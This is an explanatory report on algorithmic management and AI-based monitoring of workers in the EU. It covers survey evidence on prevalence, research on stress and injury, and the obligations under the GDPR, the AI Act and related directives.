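The most recent figures come from a Flash Eurobarometer, a short Commission survey, published in October 2026. It covered small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "mid-caps". *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that 42% of these companies used AI or algorithmic management and that 36% named performance monitoring among their current applications.

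The 36% could be a share of the companies that use such technology or a share of all companies in the survey. For every 1,000 companies, the two readings give very different results:

- If it is a share of users, 420 companies use AI or algorithmic management and 36% of those, or about 151, monitor performance with it. That is 15% of all companies.
- If it is a share of all companies, 360 monitor performance this way. They would make up 86% of the 420 users.

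Aloisi and De Stefano do not say which reading is correct. The phrase "among their current applications" fits the first better, because only companies that use the technology have applications to name. It would also be surprising if nearly nine in ten companies using AI monitored performance, since many adopt it to write texts or answer customers. But neither point is conclusive, and 15% is the safer figure to quote as a minimum.

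The 42% figure has a similar weakness because it combines AI with algorithmic management. It could include a company that uses a chatbot for marketing but no software to manage its staff. The survey also left out the largest companies, where algorithmic management is most common.

### Countries, sectors and company size

The 2024 surveys give conflicting results on which countries use the most software to manage workers. The table shows some of the largest differences, using data from De Micheli and colleagues.

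| Country | Workers for whom a program performs at least one function (Eurofound) | Workers who say their workplace uses such tools (Special Eurobarometer) | Companies that use such tools (EU-OSHA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 42.3% | 51.3% | 14.5% |
| Denmark | 70.1% | 47.0% | 17.6% |
| Netherlands | 65.9% | 41.3% | 10.7% |
| Romania | 41.9% | 68.8% | 14.6% |
| Finland | 41.7% | 69.1% | 31.2% |
| Germany | 38.1% | 47.5% | 16.5% |
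| Greece | 27.2% | 36.1% | 6.0% |

Denmark has the highest share in the Eurofound survey but is below average in the Eurobarometer, and the Netherlands is second in one and near the bottom in the other. Greece is at or close to the bottom in all three surveys. Apart from that, the data do not justify a ranking, because a government could usually find a survey to support calling its country either a leader or a laggard.

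The differences between sectors are easier to trust because Eurofound's two analyses broadly agree on them. Under the broad definition, which gives 42.3% overall, the share is 69% in financial services, 56% in transport, 45% in industry, 30% in construction and 24% in agriculture. Under the stricter definition, a program monitors the performance of about a third of workers in financial services, twice the average. Eurofound says regulatory compliance may partly explain the high shares in finance and transport. For example, a bank may have to record its traders' calls, and a haulage company may have to record its drivers' hours.

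Office workers report algorithmic management more often than manual workers. On the broad definition, the share is 55% among clerical staff (who include many call centre agents), 45% among machine operators, and 25% in elementary occupations such as cleaning and labouring. People with university degrees are more likely to report it than people with little schooling. Someone who processes insurance claims is a more typical case than the warehouse and delivery app workers who get most of the attention in public debate.

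Sector averages can still hide workplaces where the practice is the norm. *Computer in command*, a series of studies from the centre-left European think tank FEPS, includes a survey of Danish trade union members in which algorithmic management was already quite widespread in warehouses, customer service and telemarketing. The survey covered only union members, so it cannot show how common the practice is among Danish workers in general, but it suggests that Romani chose examples from the right industries.

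Algorithmic management is also generally more common in larger companies. In the Eurofound data, 31% of employees in companies with fewer than ten staff report at least one of the three functions, compared with 53% in companies with more than 250. EU-OSHA's survey shows a similar pattern, with 28% of large companies and 13% of the smallest. In the Netherlands, however, employees of small companies report slightly more algorithmic management than those of large ones.

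Among employees with a union or safety representative at work, 47% report algorithmic management, against 32% of those without one. De Micheli and colleagues attribute the gap, probably correctly, to the fact that workplaces with representatives tend to be larger and more formally organised. It doesn't mean that unions attract monitoring software or fail to keep it out.

### Is the practice growing?

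The number of EU workers managed by software is probably growing, but the evidence for growth is much weaker than the evidence for current use. Eurofound first asked workers its three questions in 2024, so it has no earlier results for comparison. The four surveys that De Micheli and colleagues compare are also all from 2024.

Their study uses a model to project that the share of workers affected could rise from 42.3% to 55.5% in the medium term. The Commission's 2025 study relied on a Delphi survey, in which experts give forecasts over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. The experts thought that algorithmic management would most likely grow by 3% to 6% a year over ten years. The sentence that Parliament quotes could mean growth relative to the current level, which would raise the share of companies from a quarter to between 34% and 45%, or growth in percentage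 points, which would raise it to between 55% and 85%.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, tracks companies' use of AI in general. It found that the share of companies with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8% in 2023 to about 20% in 2025, according to EESC (2026), a note from the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups. Among large companies, the share was 55% in 2025. But a company counts even if it uses AI only for translation or stock control, so these figures don't show whether more employers use it to manage staff.

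Digital management tools can be common even where few companies use AI. In Romania, only 5% of companies use AI, the lowest share in the EU, yet 69% of Romanian workers in the Eurobarometer say their workplace uses digital tools to manage people.

Companies that count as users may also use the technology very little. PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users* reports on a June 2026 European Central Bank study in which 70% of companies used AI but only 7% of those in the euro area did so intensively. The OECD survey measures the intensity of algorithmic management by counting tools. Over three quarters of American companies used ten or more, while European companies typically used three to five. These counts do not show how many workers each tool affects, but Eurofound's answer scale gives some idea of how much algorithmic management individual workers experience.

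### How intrusive is the monitoring?

Several surveys cover part of this question, but none covers all of it. The OECD asked specifically about some intrusive tools, such as those that track tone of voice or fatigue. In the AIM-WORK survey, digital monitoring, including its most intrusive forms, was most common in some central and eastern European countries.

The most detailed figures come from Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), which covers people who work remotely through online platforms, for example as software developers or teachers. Platforms track the time of about three quarters of them, monitor the communications of two thirds and watch the screens of half. This group is small and unusual, and its rates cannot be generalised to conventional employees, whose managers can often see them at work.

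In a general survey, an accountant whose manager receives a monthly count of completed files could truthfully answer that a program monitors their performance "to a large extent". So could a warehouse worker whose scanner records every pause of more than a minute. The surveys do not record how detailed the measurements are, how long the employer keeps them, whether the targets are achievable or what happens to workers who miss them. In the French Amazon case, the regulator objected to exactly these kinds of detail, which it found only through an inspection.

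The surveys also do not measure AI separately. Eurofound asked about a "computer programme" and the OECD about "software", and most workers could not say which technique their employer's system uses. There is therefore no reliable estimate of how many people in the EU have their work monitored or directed by AI rather than by simpler software. Eurofound recommends investing more in research on company practices, including how different tools combine within the same workplace.

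## Does monitoring by software harm workers' health?

Monitoring by software probably adds to workers' stress. The average effect in existing studies is small, but it varies widely with what the software does. Romani claimed that a stress epidemic in Europe is escalating, that software which sets the pace of work and tracks workers' movements increases stress and fatigue, and that such software also raises injury rates. The second claim has the best support. Work stress is common, but the figures show little recent growth, and the strongest evidence on injuries comes from one company's American warehouses.

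### Is work stress in Europe rising?

The 29% figure that a Commission official cited at the April meeting comes from OSH Pulse, a survey by the safety agency EU-OSHA. Interviewers telephoned 28,220 workers in the EU, Iceland and Norway in spring 2025 (Belli and De Keulenaer, 2025, *OSH Pulse 2025*). EU-OSHA ran a similar survey in 2022 (Leclerc, De Keulenaer and Belli, 2022, *OSH Pulse*). The table compares the 2022 survey's EU results with the 2025 figures from EU-OSHA's *Climate risks*.

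| Share of EU workers who report | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stress, depression or anxiety caused or made worse by work | 27% | 29% |
| Overall fatigue caused or made worse by work | 37% | 37% |
| Severe time pressure or too much work | 46% | 44% |

Stress rose by about two percentage points, fatigue stayed the same and time pressure fell slightly. Chance alone would rarely produce a two-point difference in samples this large, but Belli and De Keulenaer warn that the wording of some questions changed between the surveys, so a gap this small may not be real.

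The pandemic also makes the 2022 survey an awkward baseline. In that survey, 44% of workers said COVID-19 had increased their stress at work, so reported stress should have fallen by 2025 as life returned to normal. It didn't, which gives Romani some support. But about half of the workers also said the pandemic had made it easier to talk about stress, which may make people more willing to report it in a survey. Even so, more than six in ten workers in Greece, Cyprus, France and Italy fear negative consequences if they discuss their mental health with their manager, according to Euronews (2026).

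High work intensity is a known cause of stress, and the European Parliament paper for the April meeting notes that intensity in the EU has increased since 2010. But Eurofound found in its 2024 survey that most physical risks at work had declined and that four fifths of workers were in good or very good health.

The ETUC's *Workplace stress epidemic killing 10,000 people a year* bases its figure on 6,190 deaths from heart disease and 4,843 suicides in the EU and the United Kingdom. The data date back to 2015, according to Euronews' *More than €100 billion a year* (2025). An estimate for one year may show that the problem is serious, but showing that it is getting worse would require a second estimate made in the same way.

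### Stress among people who work under such software

Eurofound's October 2026 study of algorithmic management is the most direct test of Romani's second claim in conventional workplaces. It compared employees who reported automated monitoring, task allocation or scheduling with those who did not.

Their central measure is "job strain", which means the demands of a job exceed its resources. Demands include deadlines, heavy lifting and angry customers. Resources include a say in how to do the work and help from colleagues. A nurse on a full ward may have a demanding job without strain if the ward has enough staff and the nurse controls the order of tasks. With two colleagues missing, the same job would be strained. In Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Telephone Survey 2021* (2025), about 30% of workers were in strained jobs.

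Eurofound found that employees under algorithmic management reported more demands of almost every kind, with the largest differences in the amount of work, time pressure and emotional demands. They were also more likely to have strained jobs. The link with strain was strongest for automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and weakest for automated task allocation.

Among people whose jobs were already strained, those whose performance was also monitored by software reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family life, and less engagement with their work. The combination was worse than the two factors added together, although Eurofound describes the extra effect as small. In an invented example, 20% of employees with neither problem are exhausted, compared with 23% of those with monitoring alone and 40% of those with strain alone. Adding the two increases would predict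 43% for people with both, so a result of 45% would mean an extra effect of 2 percentage points.

Task allocation made no difference in strained jobs. Automated scheduling seemed to soften the effects of strain a little, but the result was only marginally significant and could be due to chance. The finding that people with automated schedules have more strained jobs still stands.

Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used AIM-WORK, the Joint Research Centre's survey, to compare individual practices. Overall, workers under algorithmic management had less autonomy, found it harder to take breaks and reported more stress. Software that directs how people carry out a task, or how fast, was most strongly linked to intense work and lack of discretion. Romani's warehouse example fits this pattern. The negative outcomes tended to be worse for workers subject to several practices at once.

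In an earlier report on the same survey, Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) grouped workers by the combination of digital monitoring and algorithmic management they experienced. Some combinations had no significant link with working conditions. Conditions were generally worse for workers who experienced every form together and for those under the combinations most common in manual work. An office worker whose employer digitally records arrival times may therefore be no worse off, while a warehouse picker with a scanner, an automated target and an automated appraisal is probably worse off.

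Other surveys have found associations in the same direction, some of them stronger. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review of 39 studies from 2022 to 2024. One of these, which used EU-OSHA's 2022 survey, found that each one-unit increase on an index of algorithmic management was associated with 21% more psychosocial risks and 16.5% more health problems. These are relative increases, so if ten workers had 20 health problems between them, 16.5% more would be about 23.

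The review also covers the FEPS survey of union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland, in which stress was nearly twice as high in workplaces that used algorithmic management intensively as in workplaces without it. This compares the two extremes, so it does not imply that stress would double in an average workplace that installs such a system.

### How large is the average effect?

Psychologists studied this question under the name "electronic performance monitoring" long before the term "algorithmic management" became common. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, came out in 2022. Siegel, König and Lazar combined 70 samples and found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress. Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples with about 23,000 people. They also found more stress under monitoring, whatever its form, and no evidence that monitoring improved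 performance. Much of the pooled research is older than today's call-scoring software.

A correlation runs from –1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. If 100 monitored and 100 unmonitored workers were ranked together by stress, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54 of the monitored workers were in the more stressed half, compared with 46 of the unmonitored workers. Knowing only that a worker is monitored therefore barely helps to predict how stressed that person is. Most differences in stress come from other things, such as workload, the manager, money and life at home.

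Even a small effect could matter, because about 34 million workers in the EU say a program monitors their performance. If the whole gap of eight or nine in every 100 were due to monitoring, around three million of them would be in the more stressed half because of it. Being in that half does not mean being ill, since half of any population is above the midpoint. The estimate is only a rough guide to scale, because it applies an average from older studies in many countries to the EU today.

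An average correlation of 0.11 could arise if every monitored worker were slightly more stressed, or if most were unaffected and a minority were much more stressed. The Joint Research Centre's results make the second explanation more likely, because they show clear harm under some combinations of tools and none under others.

Monitoring may motivate some workers even if they like their jobs less. *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, a 2021 review, found that evidence on motivation was inconsistent but leaned towards a positive effect in simple, repetitive tasks. A packer who can see a count of finished boxes, for example, may find the day less monotonous. The review also found that monitored employees tended to be less satisfied with their jobs.

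### How a target or a score could cause stress

The most obvious way monitoring could harm health is by speeding up work. Workers with a fixed hourly target can gain time by skipping the short pauses people normally take between tasks to stretch, drink water or talk. Over a shift, these pauses let muscles and attention recover, and without them fatigue builds up. Tired workers slow down, fall behind and then have to hurry. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani found difficulty in taking breaks, which is consistent with this explanation.

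In EU-OSHA's 2022 survey, 52% of workers said digital technologies determined the speed of their work. The share was 57% among professionals, technicians and senior administrators and 42% among manual workers and farm workers. For many people in the first group, the technology that sets the pace could well be email, so the 52% figure may not mean that half the workforce experiences what Romani described. A third of workers said technology increased their workload, which is closer to that description.

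Loss of control is a second way monitoring can harm health. The American sociologist Robert Karasek argued in 1979 that high demands do most harm to people who have little say in how they meet them. A cook in a busy kitchen can prepare the slow dishes first. A warehouse worker whose scanner shows one item at a time can't plan ahead or save a heavy item until after the break. Even when both work equally fast, the warehouse worker has fewer ways to cope. In the EU-OSHA survey, 19% of workers said digital technology reduced their autonomy, compared with 52% who said it set their speed.

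Constant evaluation can be stressful even if the pace is reasonable. When a supervisor listened to four calls a month, a call centre agent could handle a few calls badly without much risk. If software scores every call, each one counts, and an agent who doesn't know how calls are scored can't be sure of doing well and so can't relax. Where scores affect bonuses, as in the British call centres, the agent may also feel that effort and reward no longer match. Psychologists call this effort–reward imbalance and regard it as a cause of stress in itself.

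Coworkers can make all of this easier to bear, but monitoring may leave less time for them. Some of the studies that Bowdler and colleagues reviewed found that workers had fewer chances to talk to each other.

None of these routes requires AI, though AI makes constant evaluation easier where the work consists of conversations.

### Why surveys cannot prove the cause

Most of the European evidence is cross-sectional, meaning researchers questioned each person once. Such surveys can show that monitored workers are more stressed, but not whether the monitoring came first or whether the same people would have been equally stressed without it.

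In this invented example, monitoring has no effect. Of 100 call centre agents, 40% are stressed because customers shout at them, and of 100 office workers, 20% are stressed. Employers monitor 80 of the agents and 20 of the office workers.

| | Monitored | Not monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre agents | 32 of 80 stressed | 8 of 20 stressed |
| Office workers | 4 of 20 stressed | 16 of 80 stressed |
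| Everyone | 36 of 100 stressed | 24 of 100 stressed |

Monitored workers are one and a half times as likely as unmonitored workers to be stressed, although monitoring makes no difference among agents or among office workers. Researchers can avoid mistaking an effect of the job for an effect of monitoring by comparing agents with agents and office workers with office workers, but they can do this only for differences that the survey recorded.

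The same problem arises with company size. In 2022, 50% of workers in medium-sized and large companies reported severe time pressure, compared with 39% in companies with fewer than ten employees. Larger companies also use more algorithmic management. Some of the pressure in them may come from the software, and some from other differences between large and small companies.

The stress could also come before the monitoring. A company may install monitoring because a department is short of staff and falling behind, and an exhausted worker may notice and resent a tracking program that a contented colleague has forgotten about.

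Other errors make monitoring look safer than it is. People who can't cope with a system may leave, so a survey of current staff misses them. Workers who don't know that software monitors them count as unmonitored, which makes the health of monitored and unmonitored workers look more alike.

The best evidence would come from following workers before and after their employer introduced a system, and comparing them with similar workers whose employer had not. For example, if a chain installed a scheduling program in a randomly chosen half of its shops in January and in the rest in July, comparing the two groups before July would be a fair test. Bowdler and colleagues say that long-term studies of this kind are particularly lacking. Laboratory experiments can assign monitoring at random, but an hour of monitored work in a laboratory is a poor guide to the effects of years of monitoring on the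 job.

Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees in China twice, but measured performance rather than health. They distinguished between "developmental" monitoring, which helps people improve, and "preventive" monitoring, which is meant to stop misconduct. Both were associated with better performance, partly because employees felt more confident in their abilities. The meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues, however, found no overall gain in performance, and one modest sample from a single country is not enough to overturn it. But if workers did become more confident, how an employer uses the data may matter as much as whether it collects the data.

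Monitoring and automated targets probably cause some stress, though how much is much less certain. The link appears in separate surveys, tends to grow with the number of practices used, and is strongest for the software that would be expected to do the most harm.

### Do automated targets lead to more injuries?

Injury rates are harder to judge from a European survey, because workers can say whether their job is stressful but not whether their warehouse would have fewer accidents under another system. Targets could lead to injuries if workers hurry and lift with a bent back, reach instead of fetching a step, or repeat the same movement so often that a tendon never recovers.

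The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. In December 2024, the majority staff of the Senate committee responsible for labour, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published an investigation of Amazon. They calculated that in each of the previous seven years, its warehouse workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those elsewhere in the warehouse industry. They also described Soteria, an internal project begun in 2020, in which Amazon's own staff linked a faster pace of work to more injuries.

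Amazon called the report factually wrong. It said that a second internal team had examined the Soteria analysis and found it unsound, and that injury rates in its warehouses had fallen since 2019. A fall in Amazon's rates would not contradict the investigators' comparison with other companies, because its rates could still be higher than theirs.

The comparison with other companies does not isolate the effect of software. Amazon's warehouses differ from others in size, in the number of robots and in what workers lift, and a company that records every minor injury will look more dangerous than one that doesn't. Soteria is more relevant to Romani's claim because it dealt with speed inside one company. But a supervisor with a stopwatch can also make people work too fast, although software makes it cheaper to enforce the pace for every worker, all day.

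American results may not apply in Europe either. The works council chair in Dortmund says German law rules out partly automated warnings. A target without a penalty puts less pressure on workers to take risks.

There is less evidence from inside the EU. Eurofound found that employees under algorithmic management reported more physical demands and physical risks than other employees, which is compatible with more injuries but is not a count of them. The MEPs' observations from their visits to Amazon cannot replace accident records either.

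*Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), by Finunions, the Brussels office of Finnish trade unions, cites a 2023 international survey of Amazon workers in which 51% said the company's surveillance systems had harmed their physical health and 57% said the same of their mental health. The survey is a useful record of workers' experience, but harm to physical health may mean aching feet or poor sleep as well as injury. Respondents also judged the cause themselves, and unions campaigning against Amazon publicised the results.

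Romani's claim that tracking leads to "even higher injury rates" therefore goes beyond the European evidence. It is plausible for warehouses with high targets and penalties for missing them, but no similar evidence supports it for office work.

### When software protects health

Digital systems can also detect dangers that people miss. In EU-OSHA's 2022 survey, 19% of workers said technology at their workplace monitored noise, dust, chemicals or similar hazards. A sensor that sets off an alarm when solvent fumes reach a certain level protects everyone in the room and needs no information about anyone's performance.

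Only 7% said technology monitored things like their heart rate or posture. The benefit and the intrusion of this monitoring come from the same data. A belt that vibrates when a worker bends badly could prevent a back injury. If the employer also receives a list of who bends badly, workers may worry that it will count against them when their contracts are up for renewal. Sending the warning only to the worker would keep most of the benefit.

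EU-OSHA and the Joint Research Centre report in a paper that automation and digitalisation can bring ergonomic and safety benefits, but may also reduce autonomy and increase risks to mental health. A company that automates might therefore see fewer back injuries but more exhaustion, and would need to track both to know whether its staff were better off.

Records of working time can protect people from their employers. A haulage company has to log its drivers' hours because tired drivers cause accidents, and the log can show that a dispatcher planned an illegal route. Performance data can protect workers too if it shows that nobody on a team can meet a target.

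Software might also allocate work more fairly. If a head nurse always gives the hardest patients to the same two people because they never complain, a program that counts everyone's load could spread the work more evenly. But it could also assign the hardest patients to whoever finishes fastest. The weak link between automated task allocation and strain in Eurofound's study suggests that allocation by software need not be harmful, but it does not show that it improves health. Bowdler and colleagues describe the evidence for positive outcomes of algorithmic management as limited and largely theoretical. They add that when workers gained flexibility over their hours, they often also came under new forms of control.

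### What makes harm more or less likely?

The risk to health depends heavily on what the software is used for. Software that helps plan deliveries can record the output of a whole team rather than of each worker. Software that sets an individual's pace or ranks workers against each other can cause stress in all the ways described above. An employer can use the software only for planning, or allow for breaks in the formula that sets targets.

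Having a say seems to protect workers most. Bowdler and colleagues found that involving workers helped more than explaining the system to them, and that worker representatives had negotiated limits on automated control. Aloisi and De Stefano point to an OECD experiment in three German companies, in which consultation improved job quality without reducing productivity. But in 2022, only 43% of workers in the EU said their workplace consulted staff about stressful aspects of work.

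Transparency helps as well, though less. Ravid and colleagues found that workers had a better opinion of monitoring that was open and less invasive, but were still more stressed than workers who weren't monitored. This makes sense when the target is impossible, because a worker who knows how the company arrived at 120 items an hour still has to pick that many.

The country may matter too. According to *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), a Joint Research Centre paper, the negative links between these technologies and job quality are concentrated in central and eastern Europe, while most links in western member states are neutral. Stronger unions and labour inspectorates in the west could explain this, as could differences in industries and in the products employers buy. The more intrusive forms of monitoring are also more common in some eastern countries.

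Employers have no generally accepted method for checking their own systems. Researchers have developed an Algorithmic Management Questionnaire to measure how far software manages people, but Bowdler and colleagues say it needs further testing and adaptation to different countries and sectors. Some of its questions, such as those about pay and job termination, suit delivery platforms better than ordinary offices. The mandatory risk assessments Romani asked for would need a tool that can distinguish a harmless timesheet program from one that sets targets nobody can meet.

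## What does EU law already require of employers?

EU law already bans one of the practices Romani described, using AI to infer call centre workers' emotions from their tone of voice, and regulates most of the others. Employers must have a legal ground for monitoring their staff, tell them about it, assess risks to their health and, in larger workplaces, consult their representatives. But no EU law sets a maximum pace of work. The most detailed rules on algorithmic management cover only people who work through digital platforms, and most of the AI Act's duties for employers do not start until December 2027. Romani's statement that the EU framework "remains insufficient" is therefore easier to defend for the pace of work than for the use of personal data.

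| Law | Whom it protects | Does the software have to use AI? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Anyone whose personal data the employer uses | No | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, ban on emotion recognition | Anyone at work, including job applicants | Yes | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Job applicants, employees and many self-employed people | Yes | Start on 2 December 2027 |
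| Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital labour platforms | No | Deadline for national laws has just passed |
| Safety and health framework directive (1989) | Nearly all employees | No | In force through national laws |
| Information and consultation directive (2002) | Employees of larger companies or workplaces | No | In force through national laws |

The GDPR and the AI Act are regulations, which bind employers directly. The other three laws are directives, which require member states to pass national laws, so the details differ between countries.

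### The GDPR and the grounds for monitoring

All algorithmic management requires data about employees, so the GDPR applies with or without AI, as the union lawyer Sonia Bastigkeit Ericstam points out in OnLabor. A list of one worker's scans and the score for one agent's call are both personal data.

An employer first needs one of six legal grounds for using employees' personal data. Consent is one of them, but it is valid only if people can refuse without suffering for it. A new call centre agent who receives a consent form together with an employment contract is unlikely to feel free to refuse. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, therefore considers consent unsuitable for most uses of employees' data. Consent can still be valid when refusing has no adverse consequences, for example if a company asks staff to appear in a promotional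 film.

Most employers rely on their "legitimate interests" instead. The interest must be real and lawful, the data must be necessary for it, and workers' interests and rights must not outweigh it. A shop has a legitimate interest in preventing theft, but that would not justify a camera in the staff changing room. Most monitoring is harder to judge, and the employer makes the first assessment. Pape writes in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a 2026 paper for Parliament's research service, that the GDPR is open to interpretation on whether, and under which conditions, employers may use certain forms of monitoring.

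Employers may collect only the data they need for their stated purpose, which is called data minimisation. A warehouse needs to know which shelf an item is on, and a single scan can record that, but it is harder to show that it needs a month-long record of every named worker's pauses. Employers must also tell workers what data they collect and why, and give them a copy of their own data on request. If monitoring is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, the employer must assess its effects before it starts.

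The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records, but they cover biometric data only when an organisation uses it to identify someone. Software that guesses a worker's mood from their voice without identifying them may therefore fall outside these rules, although the voice counts as biometric data under the AI Act's broader definition.

### Automated decisions and the credit-scoring ruling

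Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissal clearly has such effects, while choosing the order of a worker's training videos probably does not. An employer can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the employer relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

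An employer could try to get around Article 22 by having a manager click "approve" on each automated decision. The Court of Justice of the EU made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had scored how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a bank refused to lend to that person. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend.

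Bastigkeit Ericstam concludes that a decision can count as automated even if a human takes part but has no real influence on the outcome. If software ranks employees for promotion and the manager just promotes the top three, the employer may be breaking the law. The legal risk is much lower if the manager reads the files, talks to the candidates and sometimes chooses the person in sixth place. The court has not yet applied the ruling to a case like this. SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, while an employer often produces the score and makes the decision itself. But an employee whose manager always follows the score is in much the same position as the loan applicant.

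The ruling helps workers most with dismissals, promotions and large changes in pay, and less with everyday instructions. An instruction on a scanner to fetch the next item within 30 seconds is automatic, but a court might not consider the effect of one instruction significant, even though the strain comes from receiving hundreds in a shift.

### National rules on employees' data

Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt more specific rules on employees' data, by law or through collective agreements. These rules must protect workers' dignity and rights, with particular attention to monitoring at work. In another 2023 case, from the German state of Hesse, the Court of Justice held that a national provision does not meet this standard if it merely repeats the GDPR. In 2024 the Court held that an agreement between an employer and a works council must also respect the GDPR's general rules.

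Unions can therefore negotiate additional protection, but they cannot agree to less than the basic level. Article 88 does not oblige any country to use this option, so employees of the same company who do the same job with the same software may have different rights in different member states.

### The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition

Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work. The ban applies to companies that sell these systems and employers that use them, even if workers consent. One reason, given in the act's explanatory introduction (its recitals), is doubt about the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does not always express them in the same way.

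The AI Act bans a call centre, for example, from using webcams and voice recognition to track emotions such as anger in its employees, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the same example on its page *Prohibited practices*. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, so the ban also covers job interviews, probationary periods, home offices and self-employed people. The ban applies even if the employer means well, for example if a company analyses faces and voices in video meetings to prevent conflict in a team.

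The guidelines leave several practices outside the ban:

- **Physical states.** A system may detect that a driver is tired and suggest a break, because fatigue is not an emotion.
- **Visible or audible behaviour.** A program may record that someone smiled or raised their voice. If it concludes from this that the person is happy or angry, the ban applies.
- **Written text.** Software that infers emotion only from words does not use biometric data.
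- **Customers.** A call centre may detect that a caller is angry, for instance to help the agent cope.
- **Medical and safety reasons.** An employer may measure anxiety in people who handle dangerous chemicals if it would put them in danger, but may not use the data to assess their performance. Looking for signs of burnout among office staff does not qualify.
- **Personal training.** An agent may practise with an emotion recognition program if the human resources department does not see the results and they have no effect on the working relationship.

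The exception for text is the most important one for call centres, and it depends partly on the Commission's interpretation. The article containing the ban refers to AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" and does not mention biometric data. The Commission limited the ban to biometric data to match the act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Its guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice could interpret the ban more broadly. For now, an employer can measure much the same thing by analysing a call's transcript instead of its sound.

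### AI that manages workers as a high-risk system

The AI Act permits most other AI in the management of workers but classifies much of it as high-risk. Its list includes recruitment and four kinds of use after someone has the job:

1. making decisions that affect the terms of the working relationship, or promotion or termination
2. allocating tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits
3. monitoring people's performance and behaviour
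4. evaluating their performance and behaviour

The last two usually go together, and the act lists them as one use. A program that only shows which tasks are waiting, and takes no account of who does them, may fall outside the list.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain what counts as a decision on the terms of work. The Commission published them for consultation on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A decision can count even if a manager formally makes it, as long as the manager relies significantly on an AI system's output. Refusing a request for leave or significantly changing someone's regular hours would qualify. Moving a lunch break within a shift without changing its length would not, nor would assigning office space.

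*Employment Spotlight*, published by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that an employer cannot avoid the high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer. Systems that do narrow or preparatory work, such as finding a time for a job interview, can be exempt. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to assess things like their performance or behaviour. A program that scores agents will therefore rarely qualify for the exemption.

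These rules apply only to AI systems, which the act defines as any system that "infers" from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction or a decision. The recitals exclude software that only follows rules people have written, so the act doesn't cover a simple formula that sets a warehouse target.

### What suppliers and employers have to do

The AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system on the provider, the company that develops it. Before selling the system, the provider has to manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works and make it accurate, secure and possible for people to oversee. For systems that manage workers, the provider generally checks its own compliance, without an outside inspection body.

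The employer is usually the deployer, which has fewer duties than the provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, watch for problems and keep the system's automatic records for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Before it starts using the system at work, it must inform workers' representatives and the workers affected.

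Pape summarizes the employer's duties as informing workers and ensuring human oversight, which is broadly right but leaves some out. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, but the AI Act does not require employers to negotiate over it or wait for workers' agreement. Most private companies are also exempt from the act's separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights, which mainly applies to public bodies and companies that provide public services.

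A company that builds an AI system for its own use can be both provider and deployer. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers include companies that put a system into service under their own name, even for internal use. A large retailer that develops its own AI to evaluate warehouse staff would therefore have the duties of both, while a small shop that subscribes to a scheduling program would have only a deployer's duties.

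Human oversight is the hardest duty to judge. The act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, but Bastigkeit Ericstam writes that it is not yet clear how to meet this requirement. A supervisor who receives 200 flagged calls a day can open each one and click a button without overseeing anything. Checking how often supervisors change a score would help the employer detect this.

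People who suffer significant harm from a decision based on a high-risk system also have a right to an explanation from the employer. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not the full formula. The act also allows member states and the EU to adopt rules more favourable to workers, so a stronger law on AI at work would not conflict with it.

### What changed in 2026

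The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, sets 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems on the high-risk list, including those that manage workers. The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

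Workers will wait 16 months longer for some AI Act protections, including employers' duties to give notice and arrange human oversight. The ban on emotion recognition did not change.

A transitional rule could exempt some systems for longer. High-risk duties apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the recitals, the date of the first sale counts, not the date on which a particular employer buys its copy. If a supplier launches a transcript-rating program in November 2027, a call centre that buys the same version in 2030 could use it without any of the high-risk duties. The exemption covers the employer as well as the supplier, so the call centre would not have to give its workers the notice required by the AI Act.

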